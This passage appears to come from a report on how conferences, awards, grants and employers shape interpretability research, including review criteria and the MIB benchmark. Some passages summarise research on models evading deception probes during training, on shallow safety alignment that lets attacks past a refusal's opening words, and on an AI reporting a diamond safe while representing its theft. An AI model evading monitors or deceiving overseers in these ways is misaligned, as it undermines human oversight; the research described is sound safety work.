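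When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were rediscovering old results. Belinkov wrote that one paper on controlling language models ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote a popular guide in which he traces activation patching, the activation-replacement method used in the Mary-and-John study, to a 2022 paper. Two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Such mistakes are likely because the reading lists in several guides for newcomers start in 2021 or 2022.

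These complaints come from one side, mostly in social media posts, so they do not establish how often rediscovery happens. The newcomers also did original work. They discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", the model predicts "B" because one head finds an earlier "A" and another supplies what followed it. NLP researchers had mostly described what individual attention heads do, not how they work together.

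Still, ignorance of the older literature could harm safety. NLP researchers learned that, unless an experiment is carefully designed, a probe can appear to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained model. A developer who builds a deception probe without ruling this out might trust a detector that has learned nothing about the model.

The two communities have since moved closer together. NLP researchers increasingly call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders are interested in mechanistic work, and they speak at mechanistic workshops. In a survey by Mosbach and colleagues, some respondents said they had been influenced by blog posts and papers from outside the NLP conferences. But NLP researchers are still more likely to use linguistics and the theory of formal languages, while mechanistic researchers favour circuits and often follow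 Anthropic's lead.

Most of this contact has happened away from NLP venues. Mechanistic researchers prefer machine learning conferences and their own workshops. Belinkov publicly asked them to submit to NLP conferences, and the BlackboxNLP organisers invited several to a 2023 panel, where participants discussed the divide. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the NLP tracks on the same questions.

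### The preprint rule and its repeal

One reason Saphra and Wiegreffe give is ACL's rule on preprints, which was meant to stop reviewers from learning who had written a paper. From 2018, ACL rejected any paper whose authors had posted a version under their own names between one month before the submission deadline and the decision. Authors could post earlier, but they could not update the preprint during that period, and ACL asked them not to publicise it.

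On the ACL 2026 timetable, the rule would have applied for four months, from early December to 4 April. A wait that long was a serious drawback for researchers who were used to posting a result and getting comments within days, and machine learning conferences let them avoid it. Posting somewhere other than a preprint server would probably not have helped, because ACL defined a preprint as any unrefereed paper posted online.

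ACL's citation policy, which remains in force, also affects the two communities differently. Authors must cite all relevant refereed publications, but reviewers should excuse them for not knowing unrefereed work, especially if it is recent or little cited. A mechanistic researcher who submits to ACL without citing relevant refereed NLP work therefore breaks a rule, while an NLP researcher who overlooks a forum post usually does not. The policy makes sense for a refereed conference, since nobody can read everything online, but it gives more weight to NLP researchers' complaints about rediscovery than to those of mechanistic researchers.

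ACL abolished the preprint restriction in January 2024, starting with papers submitted for the 15 February deadline. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) examined 46,923 papers from ACL venues and found that the share with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. Preprinting was already growing, but a jump of this size suggests that the rule had kept many authors from posting preprints before the deadline.

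Pranav and colleagues did not count mechanistic researchers, so it is unknown whether the repeal brought them in. In their survey of 75 NLP researchers, 22% of respondents in a group of areas that included safety and alignment promoted their papers before submission, compared with 7% in a group that included machine translation and work on less-resourced languages. Safety researchers may therefore have minded the rule more than most, but the sample is small and the first group also included semantics and applications.

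The repeal may have made reviewing less fair. Pranav and colleagues also analysed about 1,900 reviews and found that papers from the institutions that publish most scored 0.43 standard deviations higher when reviewers knew who had written them. Papers from other institutions got no such increase. If the same holds for interpretability, open preprints would help a well-known safety group submitting to ACL more than an independent researcher known only on a forum.

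### Whether NLP venues steer work away from safety

Sorting, where researchers choose venues that fit their interests, explains more of this history than steering, where venues change what researchers study. Researchers were studying grammar in neural networks two years before BlackboxNLP and four years before the ACL track, so these venues cannot have created their interest. Mechanistic researchers had a different motive and a different network of colleagues. They still prefer machine learning conferences, even though ACL has had an interpretability track since 2020.

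The acceptance figures give little sign of filtering by topic. ACL 2020 accepted both interpretability papers and ethics-track papers at higher rates than average, including 13 of the 44 ethics papers (29.5%). But these figures cover a single year, before chatbots became popular, and they don't separate interpretability papers with a safety motive from the rest. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the comparison that ICLR's public records allow, because ACL keeps its reviews private and lets authors decide whether to make a submission visible.

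The track may still influence which projects researchers choose. A doctoral student with a new probe for verb agreement can submit it to reviewers who know the literature and the standard tests. Audits for hidden goals have no comparable tradition, so a student may reasonably expect a harsher review for one. No one has measured how often students choose projects on this basis. If they do, the track has helped sustain an existing interest in linguistic knowledge.

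Under a broad definition of safety, many questions about bias are safety-relevant. A model can do harm without having a hidden goal, for example by ranking job applicants by ethnicity or confidently giving false medical advice. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, 72% of respondents considered interpretability very important for work on bias, more than for any other subfield in the question. Mosbach and colleagues also found that new methods in reasoning, factual knowledge and bias draw heavily on interpretability findings. Work that uses such a finding to reduce a model's bias and measures the result reaches the level of test, which Wang and colleagues' well-known circuit study did not.

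This credit is somewhat overstated. Mosbach and colleagues' example of influence on bias research is a pair of datasets that measure stereotypes in model outputs. These count as interpretability only under the broad definition, since they reveal nothing about a model's internal workings. Research on factual knowledge also bears directly on harm only in some cases, such as finding out why a model invents a drug dosage, but not where it stores the capital of France.

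If safety includes bias and factual errors, NLP interpretability seems to have neglected less of it than critics suggest. The neglected part is mainly research on models that deceive people, conceal their goals or evade oversight. The interpretability track gives an incomplete picture even of this research, because ACL's 2026 call has a separate area for safety and alignment, and a paper on a probe for deception could reasonably go to either. ACL also held separate panels on interpretability and alignment at its 2025 meeting. This division may mean that experts on probes and experts on deception rarely review papers on each other's subjects.

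## Machine learning conferences: what reviewers ask of an interpretability paper

Mechanistic interpretability researchers who want a peer-reviewed publication usually submit to NeurIPS, ICLR or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These are general machine learning conferences, with subjects from robotics to learning theory, so a paper about circuits may have to persuade reviewers who have never studied circuits.

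### From subject area to decision

Authors first choose a subject area. According to *InnoEval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate research ideas, ICLR's 2025 list had one area for interpretability and another for alignment, fairness, safety and privacy, while NeurIPS's list put interpretability and safety together. The choice can affect which papers compete with one another, because in 2026 NeurIPS tried to assign submissions from a single subject to each area chair, who supervises the reviewing of a batch of papers.

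Reviewers bid for the papers they want to assess. ICML requires each paper's authors to nominate a qualified reviewer, so the supply of interpretability reviewers should grow with the number of interpretability submissions. ICLR limited authors to 20 submissions each for its 2027 meeting, and those it classes as new authors to one. Someone who has published only on a forum would probably count as a new author and have to choose a single project to submit.

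ICML reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. NeurIPS uses the same scales but calls the first two criteria quality and clarity. Authors can reply to the reviews. At NeurIPS they may report new results but cannot revise the paper, and the original version remains the basis for the decision. ICML allowed two weeks for this discussion in 2026, which is long enough to add a missing comparison on a small model but probably not to repeat a circuit analysis on a much larger one.

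The area chair then recommends a decision, which senior chairs check for consistency with other decisions. NeurIPS tells area chairs that they will rarely overrule unanimous reviewers. It also warns them that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", but gives no figures. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so it is harder to test there than at ICLR whether reviewers filter out safety-relevant work.

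### How many papers the conferences accept

The conferences' published totals are not broken down by subject area. ICLR accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions (32%) in 2025. In 2026 it accepted 5,355 of 19,525 (27.4%), according to ICLR (2026). Both ICLR rates include withdrawn papers in the submission totals. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision in 2026, 39% were accepted. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%) in 2025.

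Unofficial figures suggest that interpretability is growing faster than the conferences. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, classifies accepted explainability papers from 2023 to 2025. The smallest paper counts that fit its reported percentages are 46 at ICLR 2024 and 163 at ICLR 2025. These would be about 2.0% and 4.4% of all accepted papers, using the 2024 total from Paper Copilot's unofficial tally, *ICLR 2026 statistics*.

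There are partial figures for safety from ICLR 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports 535 papers in the area for fairness, safety, privacy and other societal considerations. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 30% in that area and 50% in learning theory. Whether 30% is low depends on whether it counts withdrawn papers, because the conference accepted 31% of all submissions but 40% of those that reached a decision.

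Even exact counts by area would be a poor measure of safety research. A list of accepted ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives each paper's area. One paper under "safety" is about distinguishing AI-generated images from real ones. Another paper uses an interpretability technique, altering activations, to improve mathematical reasoning, but it is listed under large language models.

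### What the criteria favour

ICML and NeurIPS both tell reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. A careful comparison of five deception probes should qualify. A replication that only confirms a famous result is more likely to score badly, because both conferences give "well-known results" as an example of grounds for the lowest overall score. By contrast, TMLR, a machine learning journal, has a certification for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work, provided they add analysis or comparisons.

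To judge significance, reviewers consider whether others are "likely to use the ideas or build on them". This criterion favours general methods over a detailed account of one model. An audit might determine whether a company releases a model but give other researchers little to reuse.

ICML tells reviewers that "soundness is distinct from impact", so a correct and rigorous case study can score well on soundness even if its contribution is modest. But to earn an overall recommendation of "accept", a paper must have high impact on at least one part of AI, or moderate-to-high impact on several.

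In 2026 NeurIPS also asked authors to choose a contribution type, which changes how reviewers interpret the criteria. One type is for negative results, which must be surprising, concern an important question and come with an analysis of why they happened. A study showing that a popular interpretability tool cannot find hidden goals could qualify, but an audit that finds no hidden goal in a model everyone already trusted probably would not, even if the developer badly needed to know.

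Such an audit might do better under the "use-inspired" type, which covers work that meets an existing need outside the NeurIPS community. NeurIPS tells reviewers of these papers to expect unusual datasets and to compare methods with whatever practitioners already use. The authors must still explain what other researchers can learn from their choices about designing methods.

### Why a score is easier to review

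Reviewers have limited time. The 18,054 reviewers for ICLR 2026 wrote about four reviews each, and ICML gave its reviewers four weeks. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read appendices, which may contain much of the evidence for a circuit.

A new method with a score on a shared task suits these conditions, because the reviewer can check whether the comparison is fair and the new score is better. There is no known correct answer for a case study such as Wang and colleagues' explanation of 26 attention heads, so the reviewer has to judge whether the explanation is right and whether it would interest anyone who does not study GPT-2. With a null result, the reviewer must also work out how thoroughly the researchers looked.

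Accepted papers are consistent with this. Averaged over six conferences, 74% of the papers covered in *Position* claimed to compare their work with existing methods, but only 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model. These figures reflect authors' claims and exclude rejected papers, so they cannot show that reviewers caused the difference. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* warns that practical work may face another obstacle, because people may dismiss demonstrations of a method's usefulness as "merely engineering". It does not measure how often this happens.

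### A benchmark for mechanistic methods

Until recently, mechanistic interpretability researchers had few shared tasks on which to compare scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark at ICML to provide them. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular concept, each with a public leaderboard.

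Both tracks use four kinds of task. Two of them, the Mary-and-John sentences and two-digit arithmetic, were already well studied. The others are simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and school science questions from an existing test. The researchers chose these two because few people had studied them, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by fitting familiar examples. They tested four open-weight models, from GPT-2 small (117 million weights) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a fifth model they had trained to contain a known circuit.

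To score a circuit, the researchers keep its components and replace the activations everywhere else with those from an altered input that calls for a different answer. They then calculate its faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

*m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the one for the altered input, and "nothing" means replacing every component. A circuit with *f* = 1 reproduces the model's full preference. The researchers calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combine the results into two scores: the area under the curve of *f*, where higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best.

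The scores can disagree. If a circuit omits heads that work against the right answer, *f* might reach 1.2. That improves the first score but worsens the second, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. Mueller and colleagues recommend the second score for explaining a model's whole procedure, including undesirable behaviour, which makes it the more useful one for safety. Here are some of the results on that score:

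| Method for finding circuits | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Quick estimate of each connection's effect | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Estimate refined over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The refined estimate, EAP-IG-inputs, did best on average across the track. Replacing each connection in turn measures that connection's effect exactly, so the method's poor result on Qwen was a surprise. The researchers suggest that it did poorly because they could run it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection does not always predict the effect of removing many together. The methods also left more unexplained on the hard science questions than on the Mary-and-John sentences.

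The second track tests hypotheses about what a model computes. To add 17 and 25, for example, a person carries a one. Suppose a researcher believes certain features in the model represent the carry. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, but replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For most tasks, the score is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

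Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn which directions in the activations to replace, did best overall. It averaged 77% across Gemma 2's layers at locating the position of the right answer to the colour questions, compared with 63% for individual neurons and 51% for sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders generally did no better than neurons, which is consistent with their weak results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. No method found convincing evidence of a carry in either model tested. The score alone does not show whether the models don't use a carry or represent it in a way these methods cannot detect.

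Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important". They warn that studying the same tasks can lead researchers to keep improving scores on a narrow set of examples. To guard against this, they keep one test set private. For the Mary-and-John task, this set uses names that do not appear in the public data.

These precautions do not change what the benchmark measures. The second track rewards researchers for locating a concept they have already specified, and includes only questions that the model answers correctly. Someone auditing a model for a hidden goal may not know what to look for, and is often most interested in cases where the model does something wrong. None of the tasks involves deception or other harmful behaviour. The researchers hope that better methods will help safety work that depends on locating mechanisms, but they aim to identify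 the best methods "regardless of downstream application". Safety is therefore a stated aim under the three levels used earlier. A method that tops the leaderboard would still need a test such as *AuditBench* before anyone could claim that it helps find hidden goals.

### Running the code and testing the explanation

A reviewer who only reads a paper can miss errors in its code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads a mechanistic interpretability report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the finding holds for new data or another model. They applied it to 30 research projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. Half of the agents' projects replicated established papers, and the other half explored open questions.

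More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. AI agents produced most of the projects, so these figures are not a failure rate for conference papers. The evaluator also checked each project three times and counted a failure in any run against it. Many failures came from missing packages or incompatible software, which are inconvenient but do not make a finding wrong. In a more worrying case, an AI agent had scored its circuit on only some of the examples and got 0.66, but the replication gave 0.72.

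Human judges identified 87 failures across the projects. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed. It agreed with the judges on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it could not run the code. The three judges were co-authors, and because only one judged each project, Bai and colleagues cannot say how often experts would agree with one another. Judging a project took 2.2 hours on average. If conferences could automate some of that work, replications and case studies would become easier to review, though reviewers would still have to decide whether the research questions mattered.

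An explanation can be wrong even if the code runs perfectly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men with other jobs. A neuron that leads the model to use masculine words might represent "doctor" or "male". Repeating the experiment on data like the training set would give the same result under either explanation, so researchers need new cases, such as a man who is not a doctor, to tell them apart. The difference matters because only the "doctor" explanation implies that the model infers gender from profession.

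Lee and colleagues propose three standards. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible across repeated runs and small changes to the input, and it should predict behaviour in new situations. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
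| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict human-chosen concepts before answering | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the authors' opinions, and five of the twelve are "maybe". Prediction is probably the most important standard for safety, because developers want to know what a model will do in untested situations. Conference reviewers ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, but neither NeurIPS nor ICML requires an explanation to predict behaviour on new kinds of input.

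### The case for peer review

Peer review still gives interpretability researchers a reason to do things they might otherwise skip. ICML tells reviewers to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses, and NeurIPS tells them to reward authors for admitting limitations. Reviewers can also ask for comparisons with simpler methods. In the MIB results, plain neurons did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which a researcher who tested only sparse autoencoders would not have learned.

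These demands give good reason to expect peer review to catch errors that would survive on a company's own site, but no one has tested this by comparing error rates for similar interpretability work across venues. The rapid growth of the conferences may also weaken the advantage. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025, and its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes the difficulty of finding enough people to review submissions fairly.

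### What workshops allow

Workshops held alongside the conferences have looser requirements, which helps explain why many mechanistic researchers like them. NeurIPS hosted 63 in 2025. Its reviewing guidelines describe workshops as places for ideas that may be "only partially supported or in progress", whereas even a speculative paper in the main programme needs strong support. A researcher with an unexplained feature or a partly understood circuit can therefore get advice from people who study the same thing before spending months on it.

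Workshop organisers can also set their own review criteria. At ICML's 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were criticised by at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. The main conference's criteria do not require reviewers to raise this objection.

Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that a paper presented there does not count as formally published and can still be submitted to the main conference. Researchers therefore lose little by trying out a risky project at a workshop. A workshop paper also earns them less, because a student who needs a conference publication must still satisfy the conference's reviewers. A failed replication or an audit that found nothing may be well received at a workshop and never appear in the conference proceedings.

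## Awards, prizes, grants and jobs

Papers accepted to the proceedings can also win awards. ACL argues in its awards policy that consistent recognition makes the value of good work clearer in hiring and tenure cases, so an award can help a researcher's career long after the conference. Awards also show other researchers what kind of work a conference rewards. Grants, training programmes and employers influence research earlier, by helping determine who does interpretability research and what they can afford to study.

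### How conferences choose their best papers

ACL defines the best work as "particularly fascinating, controversial, surprising, impressive, and/or potentially field-changing". EMNLP, organised by one of ACL's special interest groups, also gives best and outstanding paper awards. In its handbook page *Best Paper Award Chair*, ACL tells the committee to consider whether a paper is reproducible and whether the winners include research that small labs could do. Considering what small labs could do should help studies of small open-weight models.

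The machine learning conferences publish more about their award procedures than about their criteria. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML narrowed its list, and *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for ICLR. NeurIPS (2026) gives a similar account of its main track.

| Conference | Published criteria | How it chose the winners |
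|---|---|---|
| ACL | Any one of the five qualities above | Reviewers and chairs nominate; a committee reads anonymised papers |
| ICML 2026 | Strong-accept quality, likely longevity, interest beyond a niche, variety of topics | Program chairs cut 53 candidates to 22; a committee chose 7 |
| ICLR 2026 | No list; members weigh their own reading, the reviews and experts' opinions | A committee cut 36 candidates to 5, then voted; program chairs recognised 3 |
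| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No list | Program chairs cut about 85 candidates to 14, heard from their area chairs and chose 6 |

Ordinary reviewing largely determines which papers the committees see. About 70 of the NeurIPS candidates qualified through high reviewer scores and only about 15 through an area chair's nomination. If reviewers undervalue case studies or null results, those papers will rarely become candidates unless an area chair nominates them. Area chairs had more influence at ICLR, where they flagged 20 of the 36 candidates.

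ICML prefers papers that interest people outside a niche, which could count against a detailed explanation of one circuit, although it also drew candidates from all eight of its main subject areas. ICLR's procedure may suit specialised work better, because committee members had to ask researchers close to each paper's subject for their opinions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge one weakness of this procedure: experts sometimes disagree sharply about which research is best. ACL can treat controversy as a reason to give a paper an award.

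ACL also gives many more awards than ICLR, which recognised three of its 5,355 accepted papers. ACL (2026) accepted 2,296 papers for the main conference and 2,163 for Findings. For that many papers, the policy's quotas allow up to 11 best papers and between 67 and 111 outstanding papers. The senior chairs of each ACL track may choose one more winner, so the interpretability track can have a winner every year regardless of the main committee's preferences.

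Since 2024, ACL has allowed extra awards for papers that stayed anonymous to the public throughout reviewing. The chairs check this by searching preprint servers, social media and the wider web for each candidate paper's title and authors. Researchers who post their results on a forum first can still win the ordinary awards, but not the extra ones.

### Which interpretability papers have won

Most of the interpretability papers that have won major awards since 2023 have no evident safety aim. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* won an award at ICLR 2023 for showing that agents trained to navigate without vision build maps in their memory. ACL gave an award that year to *What the DAAM*, which traces how each word of a prompt affects the parts of a generated image. *Label Words are Anchors*, the best long paper at EMNLP 2023, examines how language models learn from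 examples in a prompt. If the examples are film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the model's early layers gather information about each review at its label, and later layers use those labels to classify a new review. *Backward Lens*, a best paper at EMNLP 2024, translates the changes that training makes to a model's weights into words researchers can read.

Machine learning conferences have since honoured work on how networks organise information. NeurIPS gave a 2025 runner-up award to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which studies models that represent more features than they have dimensions and argues that the resulting overlap between features helps explain why larger models make better predictions. The paper is a borderline case of interpretability because it explains a general trend rather than a particular model's behaviour. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for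 Neural Representations*, a 2026 best paper, compares networks by measuring distances along the curved surfaces on which their activations lie. The method can distinguish networks that perform the same task in different ways. It might one day help researchers check whether two well-behaved models work alike internally, but the award notice describes no such test.

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, which received an honourable mention at ICML 2026, tests interpretability on a safety problem. The researchers trained language models on coding tasks where cheating could earn a high score, and penalised them when a probe detected signs of deception in their activations. Some models deceived openly, while others evaded the probe, either because their activations had changed or because they had learned to behave differently. A strong penalty for detection worked best when the researchers also kept the model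 close to its original behaviour. The selection committee found the paper's language about honesty and deception somewhat anthropomorphic.

| Paper | Award | Safety relevance |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of Maps* | ICLR 2023, outstanding paper | None |
| *What the DAAM* | ACL 2023, best paper | None |
| *Label Words are Anchors* | EMNLP 2023, best long paper | None |
| *Backward Lens* | EMNLP 2024, best paper | None |
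| *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | None |
| *The Obfuscation Atlas* | ICML 2026, honourable mention | Test |
| *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics* | NeurIPS 2026, best paper | None |

Safety papers that do not examine a model's internals have also won awards. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a best paper at ICML 2024, tests whether a weaker judge can find the truth by listening to stronger models argue. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which won an award at ICLR 2025, finds that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This helps explain why attacks that get past a refusal's opening words succeed. Mosbach and colleagues' broad definition of interpretability would include this paper because it explains a behaviour by analysing outputs.

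*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) won a best paper award at ACL 2025 for work on why models tend to return to their earlier behaviour when developers train them further. *Artificial Hivemind*, a best paper at NeurIPS 2025, found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and its abstract mentions long-term safety risks. The position paper that ICML named outstanding in 2026 argues that authorities could use alignment methods for censorship. Award committees are evidently willing to honour safety research, so a general dislike of the subject cannot explain why so few interpretability winners address it.

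The numbers of awards are too small to show a trend. In 2026, ICLR, ICML and the main track of NeurIPS gave 16 awards for research papers, two of them to interpretability papers. One more or one fewer interpretability award would have changed the share by about six percentage points.

An award does not show that a conference started a line of research. The superposition paper, for example, won its award after Anthropic had already popularized the simplified model it builds on. A fairer test of influence would compare later work on the winners' subjects with later work on the subjects of papers that narrowly missed an award. ACL's policy requires it to record the research areas of both nominated and winning papers, which would help with this comparison.

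The chance of winning an award probably has little direct effect on what researchers choose to study. At ICLR's 2026 award rate, even an award worth as much as 100 ordinary papers would add less than 6% to the expected value of an accepted paper. Awards are more likely to influence research by giving students and supervisors examples to imitate.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes a shortage of credit for practical work. Awards do little to address it, because none of the general criteria in the table requires authors to show that anyone can use their findings. ACL does have a separate award for potential social impact.

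### Judging work later, or paying for an answer

Conferences choose their best papers before most researchers have had time to build on them. LessWrong users judge posts later, in an annual review that starts each December. They nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have proved most valuable. By then, other researchers may have reproduced an interpretability result or found that it fails on another model. But many of the voters share the site's interest in AI risk, so they are sympathetic to safety-relevant work, and their votes don't show how specialists elsewhere would judge it.

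Machine learning conferences wait much longer before giving their test-of-time awards. For the 2026 award, ICML considered every paper it had accepted in 2016, used citations and reputation to make a shortlist of eight, and consulted leading researchers. This ten-year wait is long for interpretability research, since the term "mechanistic interpretability" dates only from 2020.

Funders can instead offer a cash prize for answering a specific question. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system's answers match the information it holds internally, even when people cannot check those answers. Its standard example was an AI guarding a diamond. If a thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the camera, the picture still looks normal, but the AI may represent the theft internally. A system trained to give answers that people believe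 might then answer that the diamond is safe.

The centre asked for training strategies that withstood its known counterexamples. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Entrants started from a set problem, whereas conference researchers often develop a method first and then look for a task on which it scores well. But the prize paid for ideas, and entrants did not have to show that their proposals worked on a real model. Because the money came after the work, the prize was of limited use to anyone who needed a salary to take part.

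### Grants that pay for research in advance

A grant can pay that salary before there are any results. This lowers *c*, what the researcher gives up to do the work, in the formula for a project's expected reward. A grant may also improve the chance of finishing by paying for computing power or assistants. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

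In 2021, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) made interpretability one of four themes in a request for proposals on AI alignment. Chris Olah, who wrote the description of that theme, asked for progress towards "reverse engineering" neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch unexpected safety problems. However, a researcher could make progress on reverse engineering for years without auditing anything.

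A larger request for proposals in February 2025 offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Some areas were safety problems, such as whether models can hide dangerous behaviour or pretend to share their developers' aims. Another area was monitoring activations, which can serve safety directly. Others were kinds of interpretability research, such as finding how models represent features or studying toy models. The programme could therefore pay one group to look for deception and another to improve a general tool.

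Grant applications can also discourage risk, as the comparison of project grants with Spinoza prizes suggested. A safety funder may value research on deception more than a conference does, but still prefer a proposal that is likely to produce a result.

### Training and hiring

Many people enter the field through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it has been a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. MATS mentors help decide whom to admit, so their interests affect which projects newcomers take on. Neel Nanda has asked applicants to his MATS group to spend up to about 20 hours on an interpretability problem and write up what they find.

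Such an exercise lets someone without a degree or a publication show what they can do. It also favours questions that an applicant can explore in a few days with existing software and a small open-weight model. The selection task need not determine the later research, since an admitted applicant may move on to a harder safety question with a mentor's help.

Anthropic has told applicants on its careers page to put interesting independent research, insightful blog posts and substantial open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. For an applicant to its interpretability team, a well-argued forum post could be worth as much as a conference paper and take much less time. The post could be about a safety problem or a neat circuit in GPT-2, since either can demonstrate skill.

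University departments have stronger reasons to count conference papers and awards, because people from other fields often help decide appointments and need signals they can recognise. A doctoral student who wants to be able to apply to both universities and safety companies may choose a project that can become a paper as well as an online post. An audit that might find nothing is risky for that student, even if a safety company would value it.

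### Whether money attracts people to a label or to a question

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social contact encourage NLP researchers to adopt the label "mechanistic", whatever their methods. They quote Sasha Rush, a computer science professor, who observed that researchers who have not yet started a PhD are the most excited about mechanistic interpretability. At many elite universities, student societies discuss the field and the risk of human extinction over free meals. A professor who uses the word may therefore attract applicants and grants.

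A grant changes the choice between two projects only if it treats them differently, as the invented example from earlier shows. A new method sent to a conference had an expected reward of 3.4, and an audit posted on a forum had 3.0. If a funder adds 1 to the reward of anything called mechanistic interpretability, both projects gain equally and the author still chooses the method. If the funder adds 1 only for audits, the audit's reward rises to 4.0 and the author chooses the audit. The margin depends on the numbers used.

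The evidence that funders have mostly paid for a change of label is only suggestive. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on grant databases, researchers' public remarks and their own knowledge of both communities, and they do not compare the same people's work before and after a grant. Several areas in the 2025 request for proposals also named safety problems that researchers could not address by changing their vocabulary, which counts against a simple version of the argument. A label can also lead people to a question indirectly. For example, an NLP researcher who speaks at a mechanistic interpretability workshop to meet potential students may become interested in deception.

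A funder could compare successful applicants with those it narrowly rejected to find out whether its grants change the questions researchers study or only their papers' titles and introductions. If the questions changed, more of the successful applicants' papers would reach the level of testing. Otherwise, those applicants would keep studying the same tasks.

A loss of funding would also give evidence of researchers' priorities. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people concerned about catastrophic AI risk already doubt the value of mechanistic interpretability, and they warn that generous resources could disappear if that view prevailed. Researchers who care most about detecting hidden goals might then turn to black-box audits or other methods, while those who care most about how models work would have reason to keep studying circuits, even if they had to call the work something else to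 get funding.

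## Research that AI companies publish on their own sites

AI companies pay interpretability researchers a salary and let them study models whose internals nobody outside the company can inspect. The companies can also publish the results on their own sites, so a company researcher can spend a year on a question without winning a grant or persuading a conference reviewer. But the company still has to want the answer and be willing to publish it. Its interests can therefore influence which questions researchers choose, much as review criteria do at a conference.

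### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

AI companies' practice of publishing interpretability research on their own sites grew out of a peer-reviewed journal, Distill. In 2020 Distill began a series called Circuits, led by Chris Olah. Barez and colleagues describe the series' central idea as treating a neural network as a set of interpretable features connected by algorithms that people can understand. For instance, a car detector might combine the outputs of wheel and window detectors.

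According to Distill's instructions for authors, an editor first spent one to four weeks deciding whether a submission suited the journal, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers judged whether an article was sound and how well it explained its subject. Authors often needed more than 100 hours to write and illustrate an article. The journal made the reviews of published articles public. Readers could report problems later, and if the author did not address a serious one, the journal could display it in the article's margin.

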